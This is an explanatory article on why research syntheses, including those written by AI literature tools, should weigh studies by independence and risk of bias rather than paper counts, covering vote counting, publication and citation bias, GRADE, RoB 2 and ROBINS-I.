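# Weighting evidence by quality rather than volume in AI-generated research syntheses

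## What is a research synthesis, and how can it weigh studies?

A research synthesis is any text or calculation that draws one conclusion from many studies. It can be a paragraph in a textbook, a long report on a drug or a single averaged number. Doctors, officials and scientists depend on syntheses because nobody can read all the studies. Ten large publishers alone put out about 3 million papers a year, according to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026).

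AI tools now write syntheses on request. They run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and some can search the literature and return a long, cited report in under ten minutes. Readers often can't tell which evidence such a report gives weight to. Volume-driven salience is the prominence a claim gains when people publish, cite or repeat it often, regardless of the evidence for it. A synthesis that follows salience will favour popular claims over well-supported ones. Medical reviewers faced this problem long before language models and developed formal methods to counter it. It now also affects AI agents that survey a literature before doing their own research, including research on how to make AI systems behave as intended.

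### Reviews, averages and vote counts

The loosest kind of synthesis is the narrative review. An expert reads what seems relevant and describes it in prose, deciding which papers to include and how much space to give each one. Readers usually cannot reconstruct those decisions. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) warn that a study-by-study narrative can give some findings more prominence than others without good reason. Their chapter, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, is part of the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health research.

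A systematic review fixes its question, search, inclusion rules and quality checks in advance and reports them. Setting the inclusion rules in advance is one of the features that distinguish it from a narrative review (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024, *Defining the criteria for including studies*). The reviewers write their plan into a protocol, ideally before they know what the studies found, because reviewers who already know the evidence may shape the question or the inclusion rules around it (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). They then search for every eligible study, published or not, screen the results, check each included study for bias, extract its data and analyse the whole set. Cochrane does not accept reviews by a single author, because at least two people should select the studies and extract the data independently.

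A meta-analysis is a statistical average of study results. Each study contributes an estimate of the effect and a measure of its precision. The usual weight is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard error), so a study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. A meta-analysis often comes at the end of a systematic review, but either can be done without the other. Reviewers may be unable to calculate an average when papers report only that a treatment "worked" and give no figures. Anyone can also average a carelessly assembled collection of studies, but the collection's flaws will carry over into the average.

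Vote counting means drawing a conclusion from how many studies are for and against a claim. Reviewers often do it without noticing. McKenzie and Brennan give "most studies found" and "the majority of studies" as examples of phrases that amount to an undeclared vote count. They accept one strict version as a fallback when better data are missing. In that version, the reviewer sorts each result by direction, benefit or harm, and ignores its size and statistical significance. If the treatment does nothing, the results should split roughly evenly, and a sign test measures how surprising the observed split would be in that case. This method can show whether there is any evidence of an effect but not how large the effect is, and it counts a tiny study as much as a huge one. The more common version counts a study in favour only if its result is statistically significant. McKenzie and Brennan call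 that version unacceptable because it can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Trials and observational studies

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives a treatment and who a comparison, such as a placebo, and then compare the outcomes. Chance tends to balance the groups on everything that might affect the outcome, including factors nobody has thought to measure. According to McKenzie and colleagues, no other method does this, so trials support claims about cause and effect better than almost any other design.

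In an observational study, researchers record which treatments people chose or were given in ordinary life and what happened to them, without assigning any treatments themselves. A cohort study, for example, follows a group over time and compares the members who took a supplement with those who did not. The main danger is confounding, where a third factor affects both the treatment people get and the outcome. People who buy supplements may also exercise more and sleep better, and their symptoms may ease for those reasons. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured, but not fully for those they didn't. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, prefer the term "non-randomised study" because researchers use "observational" in several senses.

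On average, non-randomised studies of health care show larger benefits than randomised trials do, though the size and even the direction of the bias in any one case are hard to predict. They are still necessary because many serious harms are too rare or too slow to appear in a trial, and researchers cannot randomise a national law. A randomised trial can also be unsound, for example if it loses half its participants or measures the outcome badly.

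### From query to written answer

An AI literature tool works in five steps: query, search, ranking, reading and writing. Consensus, a search engine for academic papers, shows more of these steps than some of its rivals. In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, the academic librarian Tay (2025) followed one run of the search engine's most thorough mode from start to finish.

The user types a question in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into search queries (20 in Tay's run). The software looks for papers that share a query's words and papers that are close to it in meaning. To compare meanings, it converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The 20 queries produced 1,004 hits, and following citations added 43. Removing duplicates and papers without abstracts left 714 papers.

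Ranking removed far more papers. The tool dropped 141 papers as too distant from the question, ranked the remaining 573 and kept 50. It ranks papers by how well they match the question and by signals of "research strength", including citation counts, recency and the journal's reputation. The screen shows the number of papers at each stage, but not why one paper made the top 50 and another did not. Tay asks what happens if paper 51 was the critical one.

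At the reading step, a language model extracts each paper's population, methods, sample size and results. For most papers behind a paywall, it has only the title and abstract. The model also labels each paper's study design, such as "randomised trial", and can get the label wrong.

The model then writes an answer, with citations, from the remaining papers. In general, having a language model answer from documents that a search has fetched is called retrieval-augmented generation. It makes invented references easier to prevent, but the model can still misread a real paper. It can also produce a summary that reflects its training data more than the retrieved papers, a risk that *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists among the main hazards of automated synthesis.

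For yes/no questions, Consensus displays a meter showing the shares of papers it tags "yes", "no", "mixed" or "possibly". The meter is still in place, according to Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips* (2026). Tay calls this a form of vote counting, though he finds some use in the details beneath it. When he asked whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the meter gave 41% yes, 12% possibly, 24% mixed and 24% no. These percentages did not show that none of the "yes" papers was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis, while the more negative conclusions clustered in those designs.

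Early steps, such as selecting papers, can determine a synthesis's conclusion before the model starts writing. Lahlou and colleagues gave one language model the same prompt with two different selections from a pool of 280 papers on food systems, one chosen by the model and the other by the researchers. The selections overlapped by only 20%. The model wrote a mainstream, technocratic review from its own selection and a critical one, attentive to power, from the researchers' selection, though nobody had asked for either slant. The study covered a single topic, and the researchers compared the reviews by their own reading, so the result doesn't show how often such a split occurs.

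### The tools in use in late 2026

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can answer from what they learned in training or from a search of the open web, while academic search tools draw only on scholarly databases. *AI Tools for Literature Search* (Lahrsow and Baumgarten, 2024), an overview that Tübingen University Library last revised in May 2026, describes fifteen of these academic tools, including Elicit, Undermind, Asta and Google Scholar Labs. Consensus, Elicit and Undermind all rely on the same database, Semantic Scholar, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The overview also covers citation mappers such as Connected Papers, Litmaps and Research Rabbit, which chart how papers connect and leave most of the synthesis to the user. *Why I Think Academic Deep Research* (Tay, 2025) reports that the older library databases Scopus, Web of Science and Primo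 now also generate answers with citations.

Deep research agents search and read repeatedly, using what they find to decide what to look for next, and then write a long report. OpenAI and Google offer general versions, while Consensus and Undermind offer academic ones. *SciExplore* (2026) tested such agents on literature tasks, including tracing missing references and combining facts across papers. They beat both plain language models and models with a search tool on every type of task, but the paper still judged them far from reliable as autonomous scientific assistants.

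In other systems, the literature review is only the first stage of a larger task. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes assistants, which work under close human direction, from agentic systems, which may generate ideas, search the literature, run code and write up the results. *ReasFlow* (2026), a multi-agent system for applied mathematics, runs its survey agent first by default. It then scores the draft survey on formatting, relevance of citations, coverage of key references and adherence to instructions, but not on how well the cited work supports the survey's claims. Starting with a review does match good human practice, since Lasserson and colleagues advise a systematic review before any new study. But an agent that mistakes the most published view for the best supported one will base its own experiments on that error.

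### Papers, sources and quality

A synthesis can weigh a claim by the number of papers that support it, by the number of independent sources behind those papers, or by the quality of each source. The number of papers is by far the easiest to obtain, because a search returns papers.

An independent source is a separate body of data or observation, and several papers can share one. For example, a research team with a large cohort might publish its first-year results, then a paper on the women in the group, then one on the older participants. In Cochrane's guidance, *Collecting data*, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) say that reviewers should treat the study as the unit of interest and that it is wrong to count several reports of one study as several studies. Reviewers link the reports together and keep the extra ones, which may hold details of how the researchers ran the study.

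Linking reports of the same study can take what Li and colleagues call "detective work". Two reports of one trial may share no authors, may not cite each other and may even give different figures, so reviewers compare registration numbers, sponsors, locations, dates and numbers of participants. Automated pipelines may do much less. The literature module of *Medea*, an AI agent for discovering therapies, removes duplicates by comparing exact titles and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of individual papers. This catches a paper listed in two databases, but it would keep two papers from the same cohort if their titles differed. Medea then scores each paper for relevance and study type, so it takes some account of study design.

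Quality is about how far to trust each source. Reviewers assess its risk of bias, the chance that the study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Randomisation matters a great deal to that judgement, but so do missing data, selective reporting and how the researchers measured the outcome.

An invented example shows how the three measures differ. Twelve papers address whether a supplement relieves a symptom. Nine report a benefit, but they draw on only three observational cohorts. The other three papers each describe an independent randomised trial, and none of these trials found a benefit.

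| Source | Design | Papers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A | Observational | 3 | Benefit |
| Cohort B | Observational | 3 | Benefit |
| Cohort C | Observational | 3 | Benefit |
| Trial 1 | Randomised | 1 | No benefit |
| Trial 2 | Randomised | 1 | No benefit |
| Trial 3 | Randomised | 1 | No benefit |

A vote count of the papers is 9 to 3 for the supplement, which a meter would display as 75% "yes", but a count of independent sources is 3 to 3. The six extra papers may add detail about the cohorts, but they don't test the supplement in any new group of people.

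Study quality can break the tie, but not automatically. Confounding could explain the benefit in all three cohorts, particularly if health-conscious people were more likely to take the supplement in each. That kind of confounding cannot explain the trials' results, because chance decided who took the supplement. If the trials were well run and large enough to detect a worthwhile effect, the evidence leans against the supplement. If they were tiny, they could have missed a real benefit, and nobody knows yet whether the supplement works. To decide between these readings, reviewers need to consider the size and precision of each result and rate the certainty of the evidence as a whole, most often with a system called GRADE.

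## Why is the number of papers behind a claim a poor guide to its truth?

When many people study a question separately and most of them reach the same answer, their agreement is usually evidence that the answer is right. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which that evidence is strong. His theorem is the best argument for counting papers, but counting can mislead when those conditions don't hold.

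### When counting works

In Condorcet's jury theorem, a group settles a yes/no question by majority vote, and each voter independently picks the correct answer with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With p at 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

If each voter is less than 50% likely to be right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best group is a single voter. When each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%.

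The theorem can be applied to a research literature by treating each paper as a voter and its result as a vote. Counting works if each paper is more likely than not to give the right answer, the papers' errors are unrelated, and every vote is counted. Research literatures often fail all three conditions, and most readers see only the papers that other papers cite.

### Small studies miss real effects

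A study's power is its probability of producing a statistically significant result when the effect it looks for is real. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and it is often low. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) notes that single laboratories rarely gather enough participants for a precise estimate.

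Suppose a treatment works, each study of it has 30% power, and a reviewer accepts the treatment if more than half of the studies find a significant result. The probability of acceptance is 4.7% with ten studies, 0.6% with thirty, and about one in 100,000 with a hundred. Each new study adds evidence but makes this vote count more likely to miss the effect. The statisticians Hedges and Olkin showed in the 1980s that when power is low, vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies goes to infinity (summarised in a lecture on meta-analysis, Viechtbauer, 2016).

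Together, the ten studies still contain plenty of evidence. With 30% power, a study's estimate lies on average about 1.4 standard errors from zero. If all ten measure the same effect equally precisely, averaging them divides the standard error by the square root of ten, so the combined estimate lies on average about 4.5 of its own standard errors from zero. A meta-analysis would then detect the effect more than 99% of the time.

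Counting how many studies find an effect in each direction would also work here, since each study has about a 92% chance of getting the direction right, well above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem. McKenzie and Brennan accept this method as a fallback.

Vote counts can also point to effects that probably don't exist. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online textbook, gives a hypothetical example in which two very small studies, with 50 participants between them, report large effects, and a later, more serious study with 550 participants finds an effect close to zero. The vote is still 2 to 1 for the effect.

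### Papers that share their errors

Independence is harder to check than power, because papers rarely announce what they have in common. A short calculation shows how much it matters.

Take n papers that estimate the same effect. Each estimate misses the truth by some error, and the errors all have the same variance, σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two papers. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. To get the variance of the average estimate, add up every variance and covariance and divide by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the average has variance

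σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine papers whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent papers. As the number of papers grows, the equivalent number of independent papers approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of papers provides more evidence than two independent ones.

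| Papers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The ceiling exists because each paper's error has a part it shares with the other papers and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the separate parts towards zero but does not reduce the shared part. Overlapping participants are one cause of shared error, but papers with no participants in common can have it too. In the supplement example, a fourth and fifth cohort with the same confounding as the first three would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

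Correlations between real papers vary more than the formula assumes. Two papers on one cohort may correlate at 0.9 and two papers on different cohorts at 0.2, and usually nobody knows either figure. An analyst can still work out the results for the two extremes, complete dependence and complete independence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a project that repeated published studies with fresh evidence, had to do this because it tested several claims from some papers. Each paper should count once if its claims always succeed or fail together, whereas each claim should count once if their outcomes are unrelated. The success rate was 49% counted by paper and 55% by claim, so the choice made only a modest difference there. It matters far more when nine papers could be worth either nine independent sources or fewer than two.

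### Results that never reach a journal

Selective publication is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* by using records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in support of an application to market a drug, specify their methods in advance, and later submit the results, including raw data. The FDA therefore has a complete set of these trials, whether or not journals published them.

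The team looked for a journal article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which included 12,564 patients in total. It then compared the FDA's verdict on the trial with the result the article presented as its main finding.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

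Someone counting the articles would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) were positive, but in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 (51%) were. Trial size doesn't explain the difference, since published and unpublished trials had nearly the same median number of patients.

Eleven of the 48 positive articles described trials that the FDA had not judged positive. In each of these trials, the outcome the researchers had named in advance was not significant. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. Someone who read every one of these papers closely could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

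Averaging the published results did not remove the problem. Turner and colleagues ran separate meta-analyses of the articles and the FDA data. The benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA data, so publication had inflated the apparent effect by about a third. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA data, but the articles distorted the size of the benefit and the consistency of the trials. The study can't show whether companies and researchers didn't submit their disappointing results, journals rejected them, or both.

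Reporting has since improved for this class of drugs. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, seven (47%) appeared in journals with conclusions that matched the FDA's, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Journals began to require trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results, which may explain part of the change. But the newer group contains only 30 trials, and five of the vilazodone trials never appeared in a journal.

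Few fields have anything like the FDA's files. Psychologists have used another check, in which many laboratories repeat one experiment to a plan registered in advance and publish the result however it turns out. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared such replications with meta-analyses of earlier studies on 15 topics. The effect in the meta-analysis was typically about three times as large as in the replication. Statistical corrections for publication bias narrowed the gap but left it wide.

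Lewis and colleagues reanalysed the same 15 topics and judged the older literature less harshly. Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72, which could not happen if the published studies were pure noise. To see how much publication bias could explain, they then tried a worst case on the 13 topics that allowed it, discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of these topics it was still larger than the replication's.

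Lewis and colleagues conclude that publication bias cannot be the whole explanation, and they suspect differences in materials. In one original experiment, British non-Muslim students imagined meeting a British Muslim. The replication used "Muslim" as the outgroup at 34 of its 35 sites, across nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varies. This explanation is plausible for some topics, but the worst-case calculation assumes that selection depends only on whether a result is significant, and journals or researchers may also have favoured larger effects among the nonsignificant results. Either way, the meta-analyses ranked the effects more accurately than they estimated their sizes.

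*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a broader test published in April 2026, reported attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers in 54 journals. Most of the new studies were large enough to have an excellent chance of detecting the original effect. About half the papers held up by the usual standard of a significant result with the same pattern, though the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team chose only positive findings to repeat.

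The same project estimated the baseline rate of positive results in these journals from a sample of 200 papers, in which about 90% of the reported outcomes were significant. When nearly all published results are positive, one more positive result is only weak evidence for a claim. Formal grading systems treat suspected publication bias as a reason to lower certainty, but a simple count of papers can't account for unpublished studies.

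### How citations turn a few studies into a consensus

Most papers that state a claim did not test it but cite another paper, which may itself cite a third. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed such chains for one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established.

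Greenberg collected every statement on the subject from English-language papers in PubMed, the standard index of medical research, and recorded what each one cited. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations. Of the ten papers with original data that bore directly on the dispute, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to those ten.

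Three of the six neglected critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in tissue samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The 242 papers therefore relied on something close to a single source.

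Reviews spread the claim further. Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean supporting a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. In the network, 95% of citation chains passed through four review articles by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Nobody had refuted the critical data in that time, but authors rarely cited them.

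Some citations also misrepresented their sources. One paper had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. Similarly, one paper suggested that the protein might build up early in the disease, and later papers cited it as though it had shown this.

Greenberg then simulated how the network would have looked if every supportive statement had also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same measure that had ranked the supportive papers highest. The study examined one claim, chosen for its importance to the field, so it can't establish how common the pattern is. But it shows that more than 200 papers can agree on something that the direct evidence leaves in serious doubt.

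Citation counts are also an unreliable guide to which findings are sound. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers whose findings failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than the others, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations the researchers checked acknowledged the failure.

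The press release said that such papers were cited "153 times more", but Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post on the study that 153 is the difference in the number of citations, not a multiple. Gelman also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that one replication attempt missing a significance threshold is not enough to label a paper "nonreplicable". This objection has some merit, because when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy replaced the yes/no label with the size of the replicated effect relative to the original, the link with citations was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance.

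A larger sample doesn't show the gap Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported, in which unreliable findings attract more citations. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality in the behavioural and brain sciences* (2022) combined 190 studies from eight replication efforts. Eighty had replicated, and citation counts did not predict which ones. In a separate set of about 45,000 articles, those with at least one statistical error serious enough to change a result's significance averaged 52 citations, against 47 for the rest, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for factors such as year and field. The safest reading of the two studies is that citations carry little or no information about whether a finding will hold up, while Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's stronger claim remains open.

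Researchers react slowly to failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each one's citations with the number expected without the failure. Average yearly citations were 14% lower after the failure, about 21 instead of 24, and the gap grew over time. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused some of the decline. In economics, researchers may not react at all. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and colleagues, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Few papers cited the comments, and the original papers' citations did not change even when a comment had found substantive problems.

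A literature search that ranks papers by citations, as some AI tools do, will tend to put a famous finding above the study that failed to reproduce it.

### When papers cost little to produce

A count of papers also depends on how much work a paper takes. Collecting data is often the slowest and most expensive part, and analysts can skip it by downloading a public health survey. Suppose such a survey records 100 habits and other exposures, along with 10 diseases, and no exposure is connected to any disease. An analyst who tests every pair runs 1,000 tests, and about 50 will be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The analyst could turn each of those 50 into a paper from the same template, changing only the exposure and the disease, and may never publish the other 950 results.

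Further papers can then appear to confirm one of the 50. Another team might analyse a subgroup of the same survey and find the association again because many of the same people are in the data. Language models make such results easier to write up, and the agentic systems that King describes can also run the analysis. Paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, may not need any real data.

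When each study took a team several years, ten papers on a question were at least evidence that several groups had thought it worth the effort. Papers that take little effort to produce aren't even evidence of that. If the papers' errors correlate at 0.5, going from nine papers to a hundred raises the effective number of independent sources only from 1.8 to 1.98.

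## How do formal grading methods judge evidence?

GRADE is the most widely used system for rating certainty of evidence. Reviewers who use it gather every study of one outcome and rate the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. The number of studies is not one of the criteria. In *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, the GRADE chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) tell reviewers not to cite the number of studies as a reason for calling evidence imprecise.

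GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people dissatisfied with the many competing grading systems in health care. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*.

Reviewers rate the evidence for each important outcome separately, because the same studies can be strong on one outcome and weak on another. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with a review of compression stockings on long flights. The risk ratio in the table is the risk with stockings divided by the risk without them. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

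| Outcome | Participants (studies) | Effect of stockings | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clots without symptoms | 2,637 (9) | Risk ratio 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | High | No serious concerns |
| Clots in surface veins | 1,804 (8) | Risk ratio 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13) | Moderate | Interval includes a small increase in risk |
| Swelling, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1,246 (6) | 4.7 points lower (4.5 to 4.9) | Low | Unvalidated measure, no blinding |

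The swelling result has by far the narrowest interval relative to its size and the lowest rating. The studies measured swelling with an unvalidated method, and the people measuring it knew who had worn the stockings.

### The starting level

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty because of the risk of confounding. The number of studies does not change the starting level.

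Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of five reasons or raise it for any of three, though they rarely raise it for randomised trials. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but no rating can fall below very low.

### Five reasons to lower certainty

The first consideration is risk of bias, and evidence can keep a high rating only if most of it comes from studies at low risk. Schünemann and colleagues use surgery for slipped discs as an example of when to lower the rating by two levels. The evidence on symptoms after a year or more came from a single trial, which had not properly hidden upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients. The surgeons also rated the results themselves, on a crude scale, knowing which patients they had operated on.

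Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why, so disagreement with a known cause doesn't count. For example, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm patients with mild narrowing and no symptoms. Reviewers should report those two groups separately because a single average would not describe either one accurately.

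Evidence is indirect when the studies answer a slightly different question from the reviewers'. For example, the reviewers may be asking about everyone with heart disease, when most of the participants also had diabetes. Or they may want to compare two drugs that researchers have only tested against a placebo. Evidence is also indirect when studies use laboratory measurements in place of outcomes patients would notice.

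Reviewers judge imprecision from the confidence interval. In trials of probiotics for children taking antibiotics, diarrhoea among children over five fell from 11.2% to 9%, but the interval ran from 5.3 percentage points fewer cases to 2.4 points more. The reviewers took off one level for imprecision and another because the trials had lost track of many children, so the evidence was rated low. The trials in younger children had the same losses but a much clearer result, so that evidence stayed at moderate. To match these ratings, the reviewers wrote that probiotics "probably" reduce diarrhoea in younger children and "may" reduce it in older ones.

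Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge. Reviewers often draw a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing, journals or researchers may have left them unpublished. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, point out that small studies can also show larger effects because they are more biased or because their staff deliver the treatment more faithfully. The plot needs about ten studies to be informative.

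Reviewers may also lower the rating for publication bias on circumstantial evidence, for example when the studies are all small and companies paid for most of them. A review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found 11 studies, all with industry sponsors and none with more than 234 participants. Guyatt and colleagues recommend only two verdicts, "undetected" and "strongly suspected", and say that "undetected" is the usual one. This is a weak safeguard, as the full extent of publication bias in the antidepressant trials became clear only through the FDA's own records.

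### Three reasons to raise it

A very large effect is hard to explain by confounding alone. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider rating the evidence up one level if the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. In observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify rating the evidence up one level.

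A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, can also strengthen the case for causation, but it can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to develop pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The remaining reason applies when any plausible bias would work against the result. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still live longer than the others. Their poorer health at the start would make the drug look worse than it is, so the benefit is probably real.

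### The GRADE Book and Core GRADE

Two versions of GRADE guidance were current in 2025. The official one is the GRADE Book, which Cochrane (2025) says brings major changes based on decision thresholds. The GRADE Working Group now defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Schünemann and colleagues use an older definition, confidence that the estimate is close to the truth. Evidence can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, reviewers might be confident that a drug prevents fewer than five deaths per 1,000 patients but unsure whether it prevents any.

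Core GRADE is a simplified version of GRADE that a group of GRADE methodologists published as seven papers in the *BMJ*. It covers comparisons of one treatment with one alternative and relies heavily on flow charts. The group worked independently, and the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE. Core GRADE allows reviewers to raise certainty for large effects and dose-response gradients, but not for biases that work against the result, which the Working Group still requires reviewers to consider. The Working Group also discourages modified versions, so a review that claims to use GRADE should specify which guidance it followed.

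### How RoB 2 turns answers into a judgement

Reviewers have to assess the individual studies before they can rate the whole body of evidence for risk of bias. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials is RoB 2. Sterne, Savovic and colleagues (2019) explain in *RoB 2* that the tool's 2008 predecessor had already replaced "study quality" with risk of bias. Quality is a vague term and can include good practices that don't affect the result, such as calculating the sample size in advance.

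Assessors choose one numerical result from a trial, such as the difference in symptom scores after 12 weeks. They then examine five ways in which bias could have entered it:

- the randomisation
- departures from the intended treatments
- missing outcome data
- the measurement of the outcome
- the choice of which result to report

Under each heading, reviewers answer narrow, mostly factual signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

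There are three signalling questions about randomisation. Was the sequence of assignments random? Was each assignment concealed until the participant had enrolled? Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with the randomisation?

Concealment matters most. If doctors can see that the next patient will get the placebo, they may save that place for a sicker patient, so a trial without concealment is at high risk of bias whatever the other answers. A trial with concealment, a random sequence and no suspicious differences between the groups is at low risk. If the available documents don't mention concealment, the proposed judgement is "some concerns" when the groups look balanced and "high risk" when they don't.

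The worst of the five judgements normally becomes the overall judgement, though "some concerns" under several headings can also lead to an overall judgement of high risk. Good randomisation therefore can't compensate for a badly measured outcome, but it could on a scale that adds up points.

The judgement applies only to the chosen result. If patients knew which treatment they were getting, their reports of pain may be biased while the count of deaths is sound. Assessors may overrule the algorithm if they explain why. They also have to infer some of the answers it uses. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial but the paper doesn't describe how the unit generated the random sequence, Sterne and colleagues suggest answering "probably yes" rather than "no information".

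### How ROBINS-I handles studies without randomisation

ROBINS-I is the equivalent tool for non-randomised studies. *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) sets out its second version for studies that follow people over time. The developers still called that version a draft on 30 November 2025, in *Welcome to the website for the ROBINS-I tool*.

Assessors start by describing a "target trial", an imaginary randomised trial comparing the same treatments in the same kind of people. It need not be ethical or practical. The target trial defines the effect that the study was trying to estimate, which assessors need to know because bias is a departure from that effect.

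The review team also lists the important confounders in advance. For the supplement in the twelve-paper example, the list might include exercise and sleep. If a study's researchers did not try to control for confounding and the potential for it is great enough, assessors can stop there and judge the result at critical risk.

Otherwise, assessors go through six headings: confounding, classification of who received which treatment, selection of participants, missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting. For confounding, they first check whether the researchers controlled for every important factor and measured those factors well. They can answer "no" in two ways, depending on whether the remaining confounding is probably substantial. They also check whether the researchers wrongly adjusted for something that the treatment itself had changed.

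A further question is whether there are signs of confounding that the researchers missed. A negative control, an analysis that should find no association, can reveal such confounding. If people who take the supplement also have fewer car accidents, they probably differ from other people in ways the researchers did not measure.

The judgement under each heading is low, moderate, serious or critical, and the worst one is again the default for the whole result. The best possible overall judgement is "low risk of bias except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding". Syntheses should generally exclude results at critical risk of bias.

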